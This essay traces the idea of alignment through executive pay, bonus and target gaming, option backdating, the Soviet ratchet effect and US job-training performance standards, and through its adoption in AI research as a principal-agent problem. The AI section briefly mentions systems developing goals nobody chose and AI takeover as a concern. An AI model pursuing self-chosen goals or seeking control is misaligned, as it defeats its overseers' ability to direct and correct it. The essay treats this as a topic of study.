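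The UK Corporate Governance Code of 2024 keeps this sense of the word and adds another. One of its provisions favours long-term shareholdings that support alignment with shareholders' long-term interests. Directors should wait at least five years in total before they can sell shares awarded for this purpose. The delay matters because a share price is only a measure, and a manager who can sell quickly gains from a rise that does not last. The code's principles also call for executive pay to be "aligned to company purpose and values", with a clear link to the delivery of long-term strategy. So besides tying directors' gains to shareholders' gains, a board must state what the company is for and decide whether its pay scheme supports that purpose.

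### Alignment with a strategy

The second business sense of alignment is how well the parts of an organisation fit together. John Henderson and N. Venkatraman made it prominent in information technology with their 1993 article *Strategic Alignment*. They divided a company into four areas: business strategy, technology strategy, the organisation's structure and processes, and its technology systems and processes. Managers have to match each strategy to the internal arrangements that will carry it out, and business decisions to technology decisions. Henderson and Venkatraman treated this as continuing work because a change in one area can upset its fit with the others.

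Such a fit can fail even when no one is selfish. Suppose the boiler company decides to compete by offering same-day repairs. Its warehouse still orders parts once a week to keep stock low, and its booking software groups visits by postcode to save fuel. Staff follow their instructions, but customers still wait several days. Giving every employee shares would not solve this unless someone noticed the conflict and changed the ordering rule and the software.

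Robert Kaplan and David Norton extended the idea to whole corporations in their 2006 book *Alignment*. They had introduced the balanced scorecard in 1992 as a set of measures covering finance, customers, internal processes, and learning and growth. In *Alignment*, headquarters, business units and support departments base their scorecards on a common strategy, so that a personnel department, for example, can see which skills the business units need. Kaplan and Norton wanted employees' goals and incentives to follow the strategy too.

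That last step combines the two business senses of alignment. A scorecard can help departments, such as the warehouse and the repair teams, notice that they are working against each other. But when the same scorecard determines people's pay, they also have a reason to game it, so the agency problem remains even if they agree on the strategy.

### The word in AI research

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, used the word in an essay for the website Edge in November 2014. He warned that a machine's objectives might not be perfectly aligned with human values, and urged researchers to build intelligence "provably aligned" with them. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group in Berkeley, recalls that Russell suggested the term to the institute that year. MIRI had previously spoken mostly of "friendly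 AI", but it called the research agenda it published at the end of 2014 *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*.

No known source documents that the word was borrowed from business, though that title sounds like agency theory. Bensinger recalls who suggested the word to MIRI but doesn't say where Russell got it. "Align" is an ordinary English verb, so people in the two fields could easily have chosen it separately. The later borrowing of ideas is much better documented, because the researchers cite the economists they draw on.

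### What carries over from contracts and delegation

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, compares the objectives written for machines with contracts. Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify what the parties should do in every situation. An objective written for a machine is incomplete in the same way, because its designers cannot foresee everything the machine will encounter. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, counts the paper among the most important earlier work on AI and the principal-agent problem.

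People manage with incomplete contracts because they do not rely on the text alone. A technician's contract may not mention leaving the front door open in winter, but the technician knows from ordinary manners that tenants would object. If a dispute reaches court, a judge can supply terms that the contract left out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see this as the main limit of the comparison, because a machine does not automatically have the knowledge of culture and law that fills the gaps in human contracts. They proposed research on building AI that could connect its instructions to such knowledge, as people do.

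*Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) applies the economics of delegation to alignment. A principal delegates because an agent has more time, knowledge or ability, and the agent needs some freedom to use them. That freedom also lets the agent do harm if its goals differ from the principal's. Delegation can go wrong when the principal works out what they want, when the principal conveys it to the agent, or when the agent acts on it.

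The standard economic model takes the agent's goals as given, whereas the designers of an AI system can try to give it the right goals. Korinek and Balwit call how to do so a different and in some sense more fundamental question, but they think the contrast is partly superficial. An employer who cannot remove a worker's dislike of hard work offers a bonus to get around it, much as a programmer writes a workaround for old software. People can also change one another's goals, as when parents teach values or when managers and military leaders try to inspire loyalty. Drucker's hope that managers would control themselves is closer to these efforts than to bonuses.

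In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix (2026) argues that people bring their own values to a job, while an AI system has only the objectives that people program into it. In economics, a conflict of interest is neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. A principal with full information can write a contract that makes even a reluctant agent do the right thing, and a willing agent may still do the wrong thing if the principal and agent have different information. LaCroix argues that with AI, a badly specified objective can be enough to cause the problem. However, some AI researchers also worry that a system could develop goals nobody chose, which would make it more like an employee with their own aims.

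The usual remedies may not work for AI agents either. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open which methods the agent may use, when it must ask permission and whether it may pass work to other agents. The law of agency has long dealt with such questions about human agents. But Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work as well on systems that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret.

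Korinek and Balwit's distinction between direct and social alignment applies to companies as well as machines. An AI system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, and social alignment if it takes account of everyone it affects. Suppose an engineer builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, and it also increases political polarisation. If the engineer is dismayed, direct alignment has failed because the system was given too narrow a goal. If the engineer knows about the polarisation and carries on, the system is doing what its operator wants, and social alignment has failed. To correct this second failure, society has to make the operator internalise the harm, that is, bear its cost. Pay that aligns a manager with shareholders leaves the same problem if the shareholders profit at the expense of lenders or customers.

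A company can be socially aligned and still cause some harm to others. A firm that wins customers with a better product hurts its rivals, and most societies accept this. There is also no complete list of what society wants. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that no method of combining individual preferences, other than letting one person decide, can always rank every option consistently while meeting some basic conditions. Korinek and Balwit therefore ask only that AI systems respect preferences that people broadly share, and leave other disputes to politics and law.

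Some researchers think the word now covers too much. *The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’* (Grietzer, 2024) lists six problems that people call "the alignment problem", including preventing an AI takeover, making systems reliable at their tasks and securing good long-term results for society. Progress on one need not mean progress on another, and people can argue about alignment without noticing that they mean different things. One reader replied that broad labels can still be useful, as "ethics" is for a field with many separate questions. Grietzer also objects to describing the reform of institutions as an alignment problem, because this suggests that a good institution is one that gets people to carry out a goal somebody has already chosen.

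## Executive bonuses and budget targets

Jensen and Murphy (1990), in *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives*, estimated that an American chief executive's wealth changed by only $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth. The estimate covered pay, options, shareholdings and the risk of dismissal. At that rate, a typical chief executive would bear $325 of the cost of a $100,000 car bought at the company's expense. In a companion article for managers, *CEO Incentives* (1990), they reported that chief executives' total pay varied no more than that of ordinary employees. They suspected that political pressure had weakened the link between pay and results.

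A reward of $3.25 for every $1,000 of added company value looks less weak for large decisions, since a strategy that adds $1 billion would make the chief executive $3.25 million richer. Still, companies tied pay more closely to shareholder value, as Jensen and Murphy wanted, mainly by granting share options. An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. If that price is $50 and the share later trades at $70, the executive gains $20. If it trades at $40, the executive leaves the option unused and loses nothing.

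Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter (2017) report in *Executive Compensation*, a survey of the research, that cash was the largest part of American chief executives' pay in the 1970s, options in the 1980s and 1990s, and shares tied to performance in the 2000s. Median chief executive pay at S&P 500 companies rose from $3.1 million in 1992 to $10.0 million in 2001.

In 1993 Congress tried to restrain pay by limiting the tax deduction for a top executive's pay to $1 million a year, but it exempted pay that depended on performance, which included most options. A textbook chapter, also called *Executive Compensation*, reports that many companies raised cash pay to $1 million and then added performance-based pay on top. Salaries began to bunch at exactly $1 million. Murphy later argued in ProMarket that the boom in options was largely an unintended result of laws meant to reduce pay.

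### A bonus with a floor and a cap

Most executives receive an annual bonus tied to a budget or target. *Paying People to Lie* (Jensen, 2003) describes the usual plan, in which the bonus starts at about 80 per cent of the target and stops growing at about 120 per cent. Both the floor and the cap give managers a reason to move results from one year to another.

Suppose a manager has a profit target of 100 points and earns a bonus of 1,000 for each point above 80, up to 120. If true profits are 75 in the first year and 105 in the second, the manager earns no bonus in the first year and 25,000 in the second. If the manager instead delays some sales and pays some of next year's bills early, moving 15 points of profit into the second year, the results become 60 and 120. The bonus rises to 40,000, although the company has produced nothing extra.

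The cap has a similar effect after a good year. A manager whose true results are 130 one year and 100 the next gains by shifting the ten points above the cap, which would otherwise earn nothing, into the second year.

A straight-line bonus removes both gains. The company could pay 1,000 for every point from zero upwards, with no cap, and cut the salary by 80,000 a year so that total pay for a result of 80 stays the same.

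| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Two-year bonus with floor and cap | Two-year straight-line bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor first year, true results | 75 | 105 | 25,000 | 180,000 |
| Same, with 15 points moved to year 2 | 60 | 120 | 40,000 | 180,000 |
| Good first year, true results | 130 | 100 | 60,000 | 230,000 |
| Same, with 10 points moved to year 2 | 120 | 110 | 70,000 | 230,000 |

Moving results often loses some of them, since a customer who has to wait may buy elsewhere. Under the plan with a floor, this hardly deters the manager, because the first year's bonus is lost anyway and the manager gains from whatever part of the 15 points is left after the move. Accountants call this "taking a bath". Once a year's results are too low to earn a bonus, making them worse doesn't reduce the manager's pay and makes the next year look better.

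Many plans also pay a lump sum for reaching the floor. If the manager gets an extra 20,000 on reaching 80, true results of 78 and 100 earn 40,000 over two years. Moving two points from the second year to the first changes the reported results to 80 and 98, which earn 58,000. The lump sum therefore tempts managers just below the floor to inflate this year's results, while managers far below it still gain most by lowering this year's results further to raise next year's.

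### Evidence from company accounts

*The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions* (Healy, 1984) was the first detailed test of these predictions. It was a working paper that became a much-cited article in 1985. Healy read the bonus plans of 94 large American industrial companies and followed their accounts over 1,527 company-years. He looked at accruals, the difference between reported earnings and the cash from operations. If a company delivers a machine in December but receives the money in February, the company uses an accrual to record the profit in December. Managers have some discretion over such entries, though many of them result from ordinary business.

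Healy expected managers to lower earnings when they were below the bonus plan's floor or above its cap, and to raise them in between. Under plans with both limits, negative accruals were more common outside the limits than between them, as he expected. Under plans with only a floor, the evidence was mixed. Accruals averaged −3.7 per cent of assets below the floor and −1.6 per cent above it, but the share of companies with negative accruals was about the same in both groups.

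Healy acknowledged a weakness in his method. He put a company in the bottom group if its reported earnings fell below the floor, but reported earnings include accruals, so a company with large negative accruals for innocent reasons was more likely to land there. He had a better test for the cap, which compared companies with similar cash flows whose plans did or did not include a cap. In nine of ten such comparisons, companies that had exceeded their cap reported lower accruals than companies with no cap.

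One later group of researchers could not reproduce all of the results, and another found that managers below the floor smoothed earnings instead of lowering them further. Ma and Olson (2026), in *Reexamining and Refining Bonus-Induced Earnings Management*, tried to settle the disagreement with a measure that depends less on the state of the business. In the third quarter, an American company must report its best estimate of its tax rate for the whole year. Applying that rate to the year's pre-tax profit shows roughly what the company would have earned without last-minute changes to its tax expense. If a company with a pre-tax profit of $100 million estimates a rate of 25 per cent, its expected after-tax profit is $75 million. If the bonus starts at $76 million, a final rate of 24 per cent is just enough to reach it.

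Ma and Olson found that companies below the floor tended to raise their tax expense late in the year, as Healy's account of the bath predicts. They found no sign that companies above the cap hid profit for later. Companies manipulated profit upward almost entirely under plans that paid a lump sum at the floor. Those that did so were mainly companies that would otherwise have missed the floor, and the manipulation fell sharply once they had reached it. The sample is small and covers only companies whose bonuses depend on after-tax profit under standard accounting rules.

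Another way to detect gaming is to compare how many companies narrowly miss a goal with how many narrowly beat it. If nobody managed the results, the two numbers should be about equal. *Compensation goals and firm performance* (Bennett, Bettis, Gopalan and colleagues, 2016; final version 2017) compared goals with reported results for 5,810 awards to chief executives at 974 American companies. More companies narrowly beat their goals than narrowly missed them. The pattern was clearest for earnings-per-share goals. It disappeared when the goal was a rank among rival companies, which an executive cannot know until the rivals have published their own results.

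Executives can reach a goal through honest extra effort, so a bunching of results just above the goal does not by itself prove gaming. However, companies that narrowly beat a goal for earnings per share had higher accruals, relative to the level expected for their circumstances, and smaller increases in research spending than companies that narrowly missed. Those that narrowly beat a profit goal held back selling and administrative costs. Bennett and his colleagues do not claim that the goals caused these differences, because boards choose the goals and executives help to shape them.

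For most targets in the study, pay did not jump when the target was met, so bonuses cannot fully explain the bunching. Missing a target more than doubled a chief executive's yearly risk of dismissal, raising it by about 1.5 percentage points, though this estimate is based on only 31 forced departures.

In 2005 John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal published a survey of about 400 financial executives, *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*. About 80 per cent said they would cut spending on items such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. About 55 per cent said they would delay a new project even if this slightly reduced the company's value, and 78 per cent would give up some value to make earnings smoother. These are stated intentions, but they suggest that much of the harm does not show up in accounting data, because cancelling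 a research project breaks no accounting rule and leaves no suspicious entry. The executives said the share price and their own reputations motivated them more than bonuses did, so abolishing bonuses would not end the practice.

### The timing of option grants

Options avoid some of these problems because the board doesn't have to negotiate a profit target. But their value depends on the share price on the grant date, and some companies falsified that date. Suppose a share trades at $50 on 1 March and $70 on 1 April. A board that grants options on 1 April but records the date as 1 March gives the executive an immediate gain of $20 per option, while telling shareholders that the options will pay only if the price rises.

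Erik Lie's *On the Timing of CEO Stock Option Awards* (2005) studied 5,977 awards made between 1992 and 2002. Share prices tended to do unusually badly just before unscheduled awards and unusually well just after. Executives might have produced this pattern by asking for options before good news or, less honestly, by delaying the news until after the award. Lie's main evidence against these explanations was that the whole stock market also tended to fall before the awards and rise afterwards. Few executives can forecast the market, so he concluded that companies had probably chosen at least some of the dates in hindsight.

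From August 2002 American executives had to report option grants within two business days, which left much less time to pick an old date. Randall Heron and Erik Lie later estimated that companies had backdated or otherwise manipulated 23 per cent of unscheduled grants at the market price before this rule, and 10 per cent after it. The rule reduced manipulation by making grant dates harder to falsify, without changing how much executives could earn from options. Some manipulation continued because some companies reported late and others could still time grants around news.

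### Paying people to lie

Jensen, by then much less confident about incentive pay, argued in *Paying People to Lie* that targets damage companies in two ways: managers game the target while it is being set, and later they game the results. A sales manager knows more about next year's customers than head office does, and has a reason to forecast low if the bonus depends on beating the forecast. Head office expects this and demands more, and after months of bargaining nobody has an honest estimate to plan with.

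Jensen describes a regional sales manager at a drinks company who forecast far too little demand to make the forecast easy to beat. The production staff believed the figure, and the whole region ran out of the company's main product during a holiday season. In another example, managers at a heavy equipment maker shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands so that they could record the sales in time for their bonuses, then completed the machines at great expense in a warehouse near the customer.

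Jensen proposed keeping budgets for planning but no longer using them to decide pay and promotion. Under a straight-line bonus, a given result earns the same amount whatever the budget was, so a manager gains nothing by arguing for an easy budget. The line must be straight throughout, because a bonus that grows faster at higher levels of performance also encourages gaming.

In 2001 Chrysler paid its dealers an amount per car that rose with the share of a monthly sales target they reached. They earned $150 a car from just over 75 per cent of the target, $250 from 100 per cent and $500 above 110 per cent. A dealer with a monthly target of 100 cars would earn $50,000 by selling 100 in each of two months, but $70,250 by selling 85 and then 115. In April, when the American car market fell by about 10 per cent, Chrysler's sales fell by 18 per cent. Jensen thought that dealers who saw they would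 miss the target had pushed sales into May. One dealer said, more cautiously, that those who were missing the target had cut their orders for new stock. Chrysler soon gave dealers two more months to make up for a missed target.

A bonus that rises in a straight line with performance does not stop a manager from inventing sales, because more reported sales always bring more pay. Jensen therefore still wanted good controls and heavy penalties. A straight-line bonus also exposes managers to losses in years that go badly through no fault of their own, while a floor protects them. Bonham (2019), in *Recognition Rules and Accounting-Based Compensation*, notes that floors and caps remain widespread despite the research on their drawbacks.

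Targets can also motivate people. Jensen cited a review by the psychologist Edwin Locke of more than 500 studies of goal-setting, about 90 per cent of which found improvements. One survey found an average gain of 16 per cent in real organisations. Jensen argued that such studies rarely count the cost of gaming, which may appear in another department or another year. He expected that cost to exceed the benefit in most cases but admitted that no good statistics existed. He also claimed that companies could raise productivity by 50 to 100 per cent where these schemes exist, but he relied heavily on one sociologist's records of a single machine shop, published in 1952.

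Removing the bonus may not be enough to stop people lying about their performance. In a laboratory experiment by Maurice Schweitzer and colleagues, people who had fallen just short of a goal lied about their performance 48 per cent of the time when they were paid for reaching it. Those with a goal but no payment lied 35 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for those told simply to do their best.

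### The ratchet effect

Even a bonus that rises in a straight line with performance gives managers a reason to game it if the company bases each year's target on the previous year's result. Suppose a manager achieves 110 against a target of 100, and the board sets the next target at 110. The manager now has to reach 110 again to earn the bonus that 100 would have earned the year before. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and a manager who foresees it will hold back some performance.

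Joseph Berliner described the problem in *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), drawing on the Soviet press and interviews with Soviet émigrés. Factory managers earned large bonuses for fulfilling the plan, but planners based each year's target on the previous year's output. Managers therefore understated what their factories could produce, kept hidden reserves and avoided exceeding the plan by much. They called this safety margin *strakhovka*, or insurance. The interviews show how managers reasoned, but not how much output the country lost.

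Martin Weitzman turned this account into a model in *The “Ratchet Principle” and Performance Incentives* (1980). Suppose the bonus is b for each unit above the target, and each year the target rises by a fraction λ of the amount by which the manager beat it. One extra unit now earns b, but it also raises all the later targets. At an interest rate of i, and for a manager who expects to stay indefinitely, the extra unit is worth only

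b × i / (i + λ)

If the bonus per extra unit, b, is 1,000, the interest rate is 10 per cent and the board raises the target by half of any excess, an extra unit is worth about 167 to the manager. The higher future targets cancel five-sixths of what the board believes is a strong incentive. A manager who will leave at the end of the year still gains the full 1,000, so the effect is strongest for those who stay longest.

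American companies show signs of the same behaviour. Bennett and his colleagues found that boards set higher targets after better results, and that companies that had narrowly beaten one target were more likely than others to meet the next. Industry conditions could explain part of the link between results and later targets. Jensen advised boards to fix the bonus line several years in advance, though he conceded this was hard to do well in a changing market.

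Soviet planners tried another solution in the early 1970s, which Weitzman analysed in 1976. It rewarded managers for making an ambitious forecast and then for meeting it. Suppose the planners' own figure is 80. They pay 1,000 for each point by which the manager's forecast exceeds 80, plus 500 for each point by which the result exceeds the forecast, and deduct 1,500 for each point by which it falls short. A manager who can produce 100 earns 15,000 by forecasting 90, 20,000 by forecasting 100 and 15,000 by forecasting 110. The honest forecast earns the most, even though the bonus schedule is not a straight line. But this holds only within a single year, because if planners use an honest forecast of 100 to raise next year's starting figure, managers again have a reason to hide what they can do.

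### The case for performance pay, and for longer horizons

Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter accept that any strong incentive gives executives a reason to manipulate the measure, but point out that evidence of manipulation does not show that a contract is worse than one with no incentive. A bonus that leads an executive to create $50 million of value and waste $10 million through gaming still leaves shareholders $40 million better off, before the cost of the bonus. Researchers who study accruals and narrowly met goals look for the waste and report little about the gain. The gain is hard to measure because boards choose pay plans to suit their companies, so companies with different plans usually differ in other ways too.

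Boards may also have good reasons for choosing a measure that looks lenient. Research described in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Executive Bonuses Might Work Better Than You Think* found that boards often shield new chief executives from costs their predecessors incurred by basing bonuses on profit before interest, tax and depreciation. The use of this measure falls by about half over a ten-year tenure. But boards do not choose freely. In *CEO Compensation*, a survey of directors and investors by Edmans, Gosling and Jenter, 67 per cent of directors said they would sacrifice some shareholder value to avoid a controversy over pay. Respondents also thought that reputation and personal motivation drove chief executives more than incentive pay did.

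Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter advise reformers to worry less about the amount of pay and more about tying executives' wealth to long-term results. One way is to lengthen the vesting period, the time before executives fully own their shares or options and can sell them. Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen found in *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017) that companies' investment grew more slowly when more of the chief executive's shares were about to vest. Boards had set the vesting dates years earlier, so current investment prospects are unlikely to explain the pattern.

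Caroline Flammer and Pratima Bansal, also in 2017, compared companies where shareholder proposals for longer-term executive pay had narrowly passed with companies where they had narrowly failed. The two groups should otherwise be alike. Companies where the proposals passed later had higher value and better operating performance, and invested more in innovation. The result applies most directly to companies where shareholders were evenly split.

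Recent changes differ on how long executives should wait for their pay. In October 2025 British regulators roughly halved, to four years, the period over which banks must defer senior managers' bonuses, to make the country's banks more competitive. ISS, a firm that advises large investors on how to vote, had long pressed American companies to tie executives' shares to explicit performance goals. For 2026 it decided to look more favourably on shares that vest with time alone, if executives have to wait long enough for them. Such shares give executives no profit goal to narrowly beat, but executives still gain if the share price is high on the day they sell.

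## Job-training centres in the United States

Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 (JTPA), the American government paid more than 600 local centres to help poor people find work. The centres offered classroom courses in a trade, subsidised training with private employers and help looking for a job. In the programme's first decade the average trainee stayed about five months.

Congress wanted the centres to raise trainees' skills, and so their earnings, as much as possible for the money spent. Nobody can directly observe what a trainee would have earned without the training. The Department of Labor therefore judged centres mainly by the share of trainees who had a job when they left the programme, along with their wages and, at first, the cost of each placement. It set a target for each centre, called a standard, and adjusted it for local unemployment and the kinds of people the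 centre served.

According to *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002), a centre that beat its standards could receive as much as 20 to 30 per cent on top of its regular budget. Centres could not pay this money to staff as bonuses, but they valued it because it came with fewer restrictions than their ordinary funds.

The department also had to decide when to check whether a trainee had a job. Training had no fixed end, since a trainee might finish a course, get help with job applications and then start another course. Caseworkers therefore chose when to close each case, and a trainee was counted in the employment rate only when the case closed. Under the programme that JTPA replaced, centres had kept some trainees' cases open for two or three years after last dealing with them, as Courty and Marschke (2003) recount in *Making Government Accountable*.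 JTPA required centres to close a case once a trainee had gone 90 days without services. The department wanted to give centres time to find the trainee a job but stop them from hiding failures indefinitely.

### Reporting at the right moment

Centres could still choose when to report a trainee within the 90 days. They benefited from reporting trainees with jobs immediately, because about a quarter of them would no longer have the same job three months later. If a trainee was jobless, it was better to wait until the trainee found work or the 90 days ran out.

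At the end of the year, centres could also choose whether to count a failure in that year's results or the next year's. Suppose a centre has an employment standard of 70 per cent and has trained 100 people, of whom 60 have jobs. It has already reported those 60, along with 20 jobless trainees whose 90 days are over. The other 20 jobless trainees finished recently, so the centre can report them now or next year. If it reports all 20 now, its employment rate is 60 per cent and it misses the standard. If it reports only five now, its rate is 60 out of 85, or 70.6 per cent, and the other 15 count in next year's results.

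If E is the number of trainees reported with jobs, N the number reported in total and S the standard, the centre can report up to E/S − N more jobless trainees and still reach the standard. Here that is 60/0.7 − 80, or 5.7, so it reports five. Centres in a stronger or weaker position should do something different:

| Position before the last day | Reported with jobs | Reported jobless | Jobless trainees still on the books | Best number to report now | Final employment rate |
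|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well above the standard | 75 | 5 | 20 | 20 | 75% |
| Slightly above | 60 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 70.6% |
| Below | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 50% |

The centre in the bottom row cannot win an award this year, so it reports all its remaining failures now to improve its chances next year, much as an executive below a bonus floor "takes a bath". The centre in the middle row will have to do the same a year later. If it again trains 100 people with the same results, the 15 failures it carried over will limit its rate to at most 63 per cent. It will then report everyone and start the third year with no failures carried over. A centre that never finds jobs for more than 60 per cent of its trainees can therefore win an award every other year.

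*An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) tested whether centres behaved this way. It compared the dates when people finished training with the dates when centres closed their cases, using data from the National JTPA Study, a trial at 16 centres. Centres waited longer to report jobless trainees than employed ones. They reported jobless trainees sooner if training had ended in the last three months of the year, and sooner still if the centre was far above or far below its standard.

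*The Performance of Performance Standards* (2011), a book edited by Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, summarises the results. The employment rate was 58.3 per cent, but it would have been 47.0 per cent if centres had reported everyone on the day training ended. Some of this difference comes from real jobs that trainees found within the 90 days, as the rule intended. But a desire to help trainees does not explain why centres closed cases sooner when they were far from the standard.

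Courty and Marschke concluded that choosing dates in this way damaged the training itself. Trainees' earnings rose less at the centres that did it most, perhaps because tracking cases took up time that staff could have spent teaching. Badly run centres might both train people poorly and game more, which would produce the same pattern. However, centres were also more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of the programme year, and people who received training in June gained less from it. Differences in quality between centres do not so easily explain a problem that appears at one time of year.

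In a later chapter, Courty and Marschke (2011) cautioned that their 2004 article and other early studies had relied on federal guidelines alone. States wrote their own award rules, so some centres may have faced different incentives from the ones these studies assumed.

### Checking the measures against a randomised trial

Even if centres had reported honestly, the employment rate would have included people who would have found work without training. Suppose Anna would earn $12,000 a year without the programme and $12,500 with it, while Ben would earn $5,000 without it and $8,000 with it. A centre judged on earnings after training would score higher by enrolling Anna, though Ben would gain six times as much from the programme.

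The National JTPA Study let researchers estimate such gains for groups of people. Between 1987 and 1989, the 16 centres randomly assigned accepted applicants either to a group that could receive training or to a control group that could not enter the programme for 18 months. Since the groups were otherwise alike on average, a later difference in their earnings showed the programme's effect. The study took seven years and, by one estimate, cost more than $21 million, so the department could hardly have repeated it every year to decide on awards.

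The study used centres that volunteered, because many of those first selected at random had refused. The volunteers resembled the other centres on average, but Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) call the study's results suggestive for the programme as a whole in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*

A trial cannot show how much any one person gained, since nobody both receives the training and goes without it. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith therefore divided participants into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, education, time since their last job and receipt of welfare. For each group, they compared scores on the official measures with the programme's effect on earnings and employment over 18 and 30 months. If the measures accurately reflected the programme's effect, the groups with the highest scores would also have gained the most.

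The relationships were weak and sometimes in the wrong direction. Groups of women whose average hourly wage at the end of the programme was a dollar higher gained about $578 less in earnings over 18 months. Groups of men whose employment rate at that point was ten percentage points higher gained about $254 more. Chance alone would produce relationships at least this strong 6 or 7 per cent of the time.

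None of the measures explained more than about an eighth of the variation in gains between groups. For women, higher employment was associated with smaller gains in seven of eight comparisons. Measures taken three months after the programme usually predicted gains even less well than those taken on the day a trainee left.

Training can lead people to study further, which lowers their earnings at first and raises them later, so a short-run measure may count some successes as failures. The measures look worse than they are because the groups were small, so the trial could estimate each group's gain only roughly. Even a good measure cannot predict the random error in those estimates.

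Heckman and colleagues also reviewed six other studies of this kind. Four reached similar conclusions and two had mixed results. The most favourable study was of a programme that trained women on welfare as home health aides. Its trainees were alike and all took much the same course, so their results were easier to predict than those of JTPA's varied trainees.

The analysis tests whether the measures directed training places to the people who would benefit most. It cannot show whether the awards made staff work harder. If they did, the awards might have helped trainees of every kind, even though the measures were poor guides to whom to enrol.

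### Choosing easy trainees

The 1982 act required centres to serve people who "can benefit from, and are most in need of" training. These may not be the same people, and critics feared that centres would serve neither group. The easiest way for a centre to meet its employment standard was to enrol people who were likely to find a job anyway, a practice known as creaming or cream skimming.

Centres chose easier cases to some extent. In the book edited by Heckman and colleagues, Heckman and Smith call this cream skimming an important feature of JTPA, but they find that eligibility rules, applicants' own choices and ignorance of the programme also affected who took part. In another chapter, Courty and Marschke point out that a centre that prefers employable people wastes places only if those people gain less from the training than the people it turns away.

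Heckman and colleagues found little evidence that cream skimming, or enrolling the people likely to earn the most, reduced the programme's total gains. They compared the earnings of the two groups in the trial at each level of the earnings range. To treat the differences as gains from training, they assumed that people would have the same earnings rank with or without it, which the trial cannot confirm. For women, the gain was zero in the lowest fifth, who had no earnings with or without the programme. Above that, it was fairly steady at about $800 over 18 months until the top tenth, where it was larger. On these estimates, a centre that enrolled a woman from the upper half of the range instead of one slightly below the middle lost almost nothing in total gains. The pattern for men was less regular but did not show a clear loss from cream skimming either.

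Direct comparisons between groups, which do not need this assumption, also gave no consistent answer. Women on welfare, who tended to earn less afterwards, gained about $3,600 over 30 months, while other women showed no clear gain. This suggests choosing easier trainees might waste places. Among men, those who already had a job when they applied gained the most over 18 months, which suggests the opposite. Caseworkers were probably no better than the researchers at predicting who would benefit, since they rarely learned how trainees did in the long run.

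A system can be unfair without reducing total gains. Many states offered centres extra rewards for enrolling particular groups, and Courty, Kim and Marschke (2008) found that stronger rewards led centres to accept weaker candidates from the favoured group. Centres therefore responded to incentives to take harder cases as well as to incentives to take easier ones.

### Designers and centres learn from each other

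In 1990 the Department of Labor stopped judging centres by whether trainees had jobs on the day they left. Government auditors had found signs that centres were focusing on quick job placements that taught few lasting skills. The new measures covered employment and earnings over the following three months, which also made it less useful for centres to close a case on a day when the trainee happened to have a job.

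Courty and Marschke surveyed managers at 13 of the trial's centres in 1994 about how they had responded. Of the 11 who answered the relevant questions, nine said caseworkers now followed trainees through the three months. One centre phoned trainees in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13, and offered counselling and help finding work to anyone who had lost a job. Others paid for childcare, transport or clothing, or urged employers to keep a trainee until the thirteenth week. Contact stopped after that week. Some of this help may have led to lasting employment, but its timing suggests that centres were also preparing for the new measurement date.

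The department dropped the cost measure at the same time, because officials believed it discouraged longer courses. Firms that sold classroom training had lobbied for its removal. Marschke's 2002 study, which he and Courty describe in the 2011 book, found that the two reforms had opposing effects. The three-month measures seemed to encourage training that raised long-term earnings. But without the cost measure, centres offered more classroom courses in a trade, which were the most expensive of the main kinds of training and raised earnings the least. The cost measure had discouraged these courses, as officials believed, but they were probably wrong to consider this a fault.

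Courty and Marschke see the programme's history as trial and error. Designers introduce a measure, local managers learn how to game it, and designers notice and revise it, which can lead to new gaming. Local managers have the advantage at first because they work with the measure every day. Designers can't avoid this simply by choosing a measure that has tracked the goal well in the past, because of Goodhart's law. Once awards depend on the employment rate, for example, the top centres may be those best at choosing dates. In later work on the 1990 reform, Courty and Marschke found some evidence that the link between the new measures and trainees' true gains weakened after the measures came into use.

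They admit that politics or lobbying could explain some of the revisions, such as the one to the cost measure. Learning was also slow and expensive, because someone had to look for gaming and then work out what to change. They suggest checking each trainee's employment on a random date within a long period, much as tax authorities audit some returns at random. If a trainee worked for only three months of the following year, a random check would have about a one-in-four chance of finding them in work. Because centres would not know the date, they would have reason to help trainees stay employed throughout the period.

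### The rules since JTPA

The Workforce Investment Act of 1998 replaced JTPA in 2000. It extended the follow-up period to six months and added surveys of trainees and employers. It also introduced a measure of the rise in trainees' earnings since before they enrolled. This was closer to the goal than earnings alone, but many people seek training just after losing a job. If someone who usually earns $1,500 a month drops to $500, enrols and then returns to $1,500, the measure counts the $1,000 rise as a gain from the programme, though it might have happened anyway.

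The new law also did not end the selection of easier cases. In a 2002 report quoted in the book edited by Heckman and colleagues, government auditors concluded that the need to meet performance levels "may be the driving factor" in local decisions about whom to serve.

The current law, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014, has six main indicators: employment in the second quarter after leaving, employment in the fourth quarter, median earnings in the second quarter, qualifications obtained, progress in skills, and effectiveness in serving employers. The State of Oklahoma's *State Adjusted Performance Levels* lists them with proposed targets for 2026 and 2027. Employment and earnings are measured later than under JTPA, and a centre has less to gain from having a trainee in work on one particular day.

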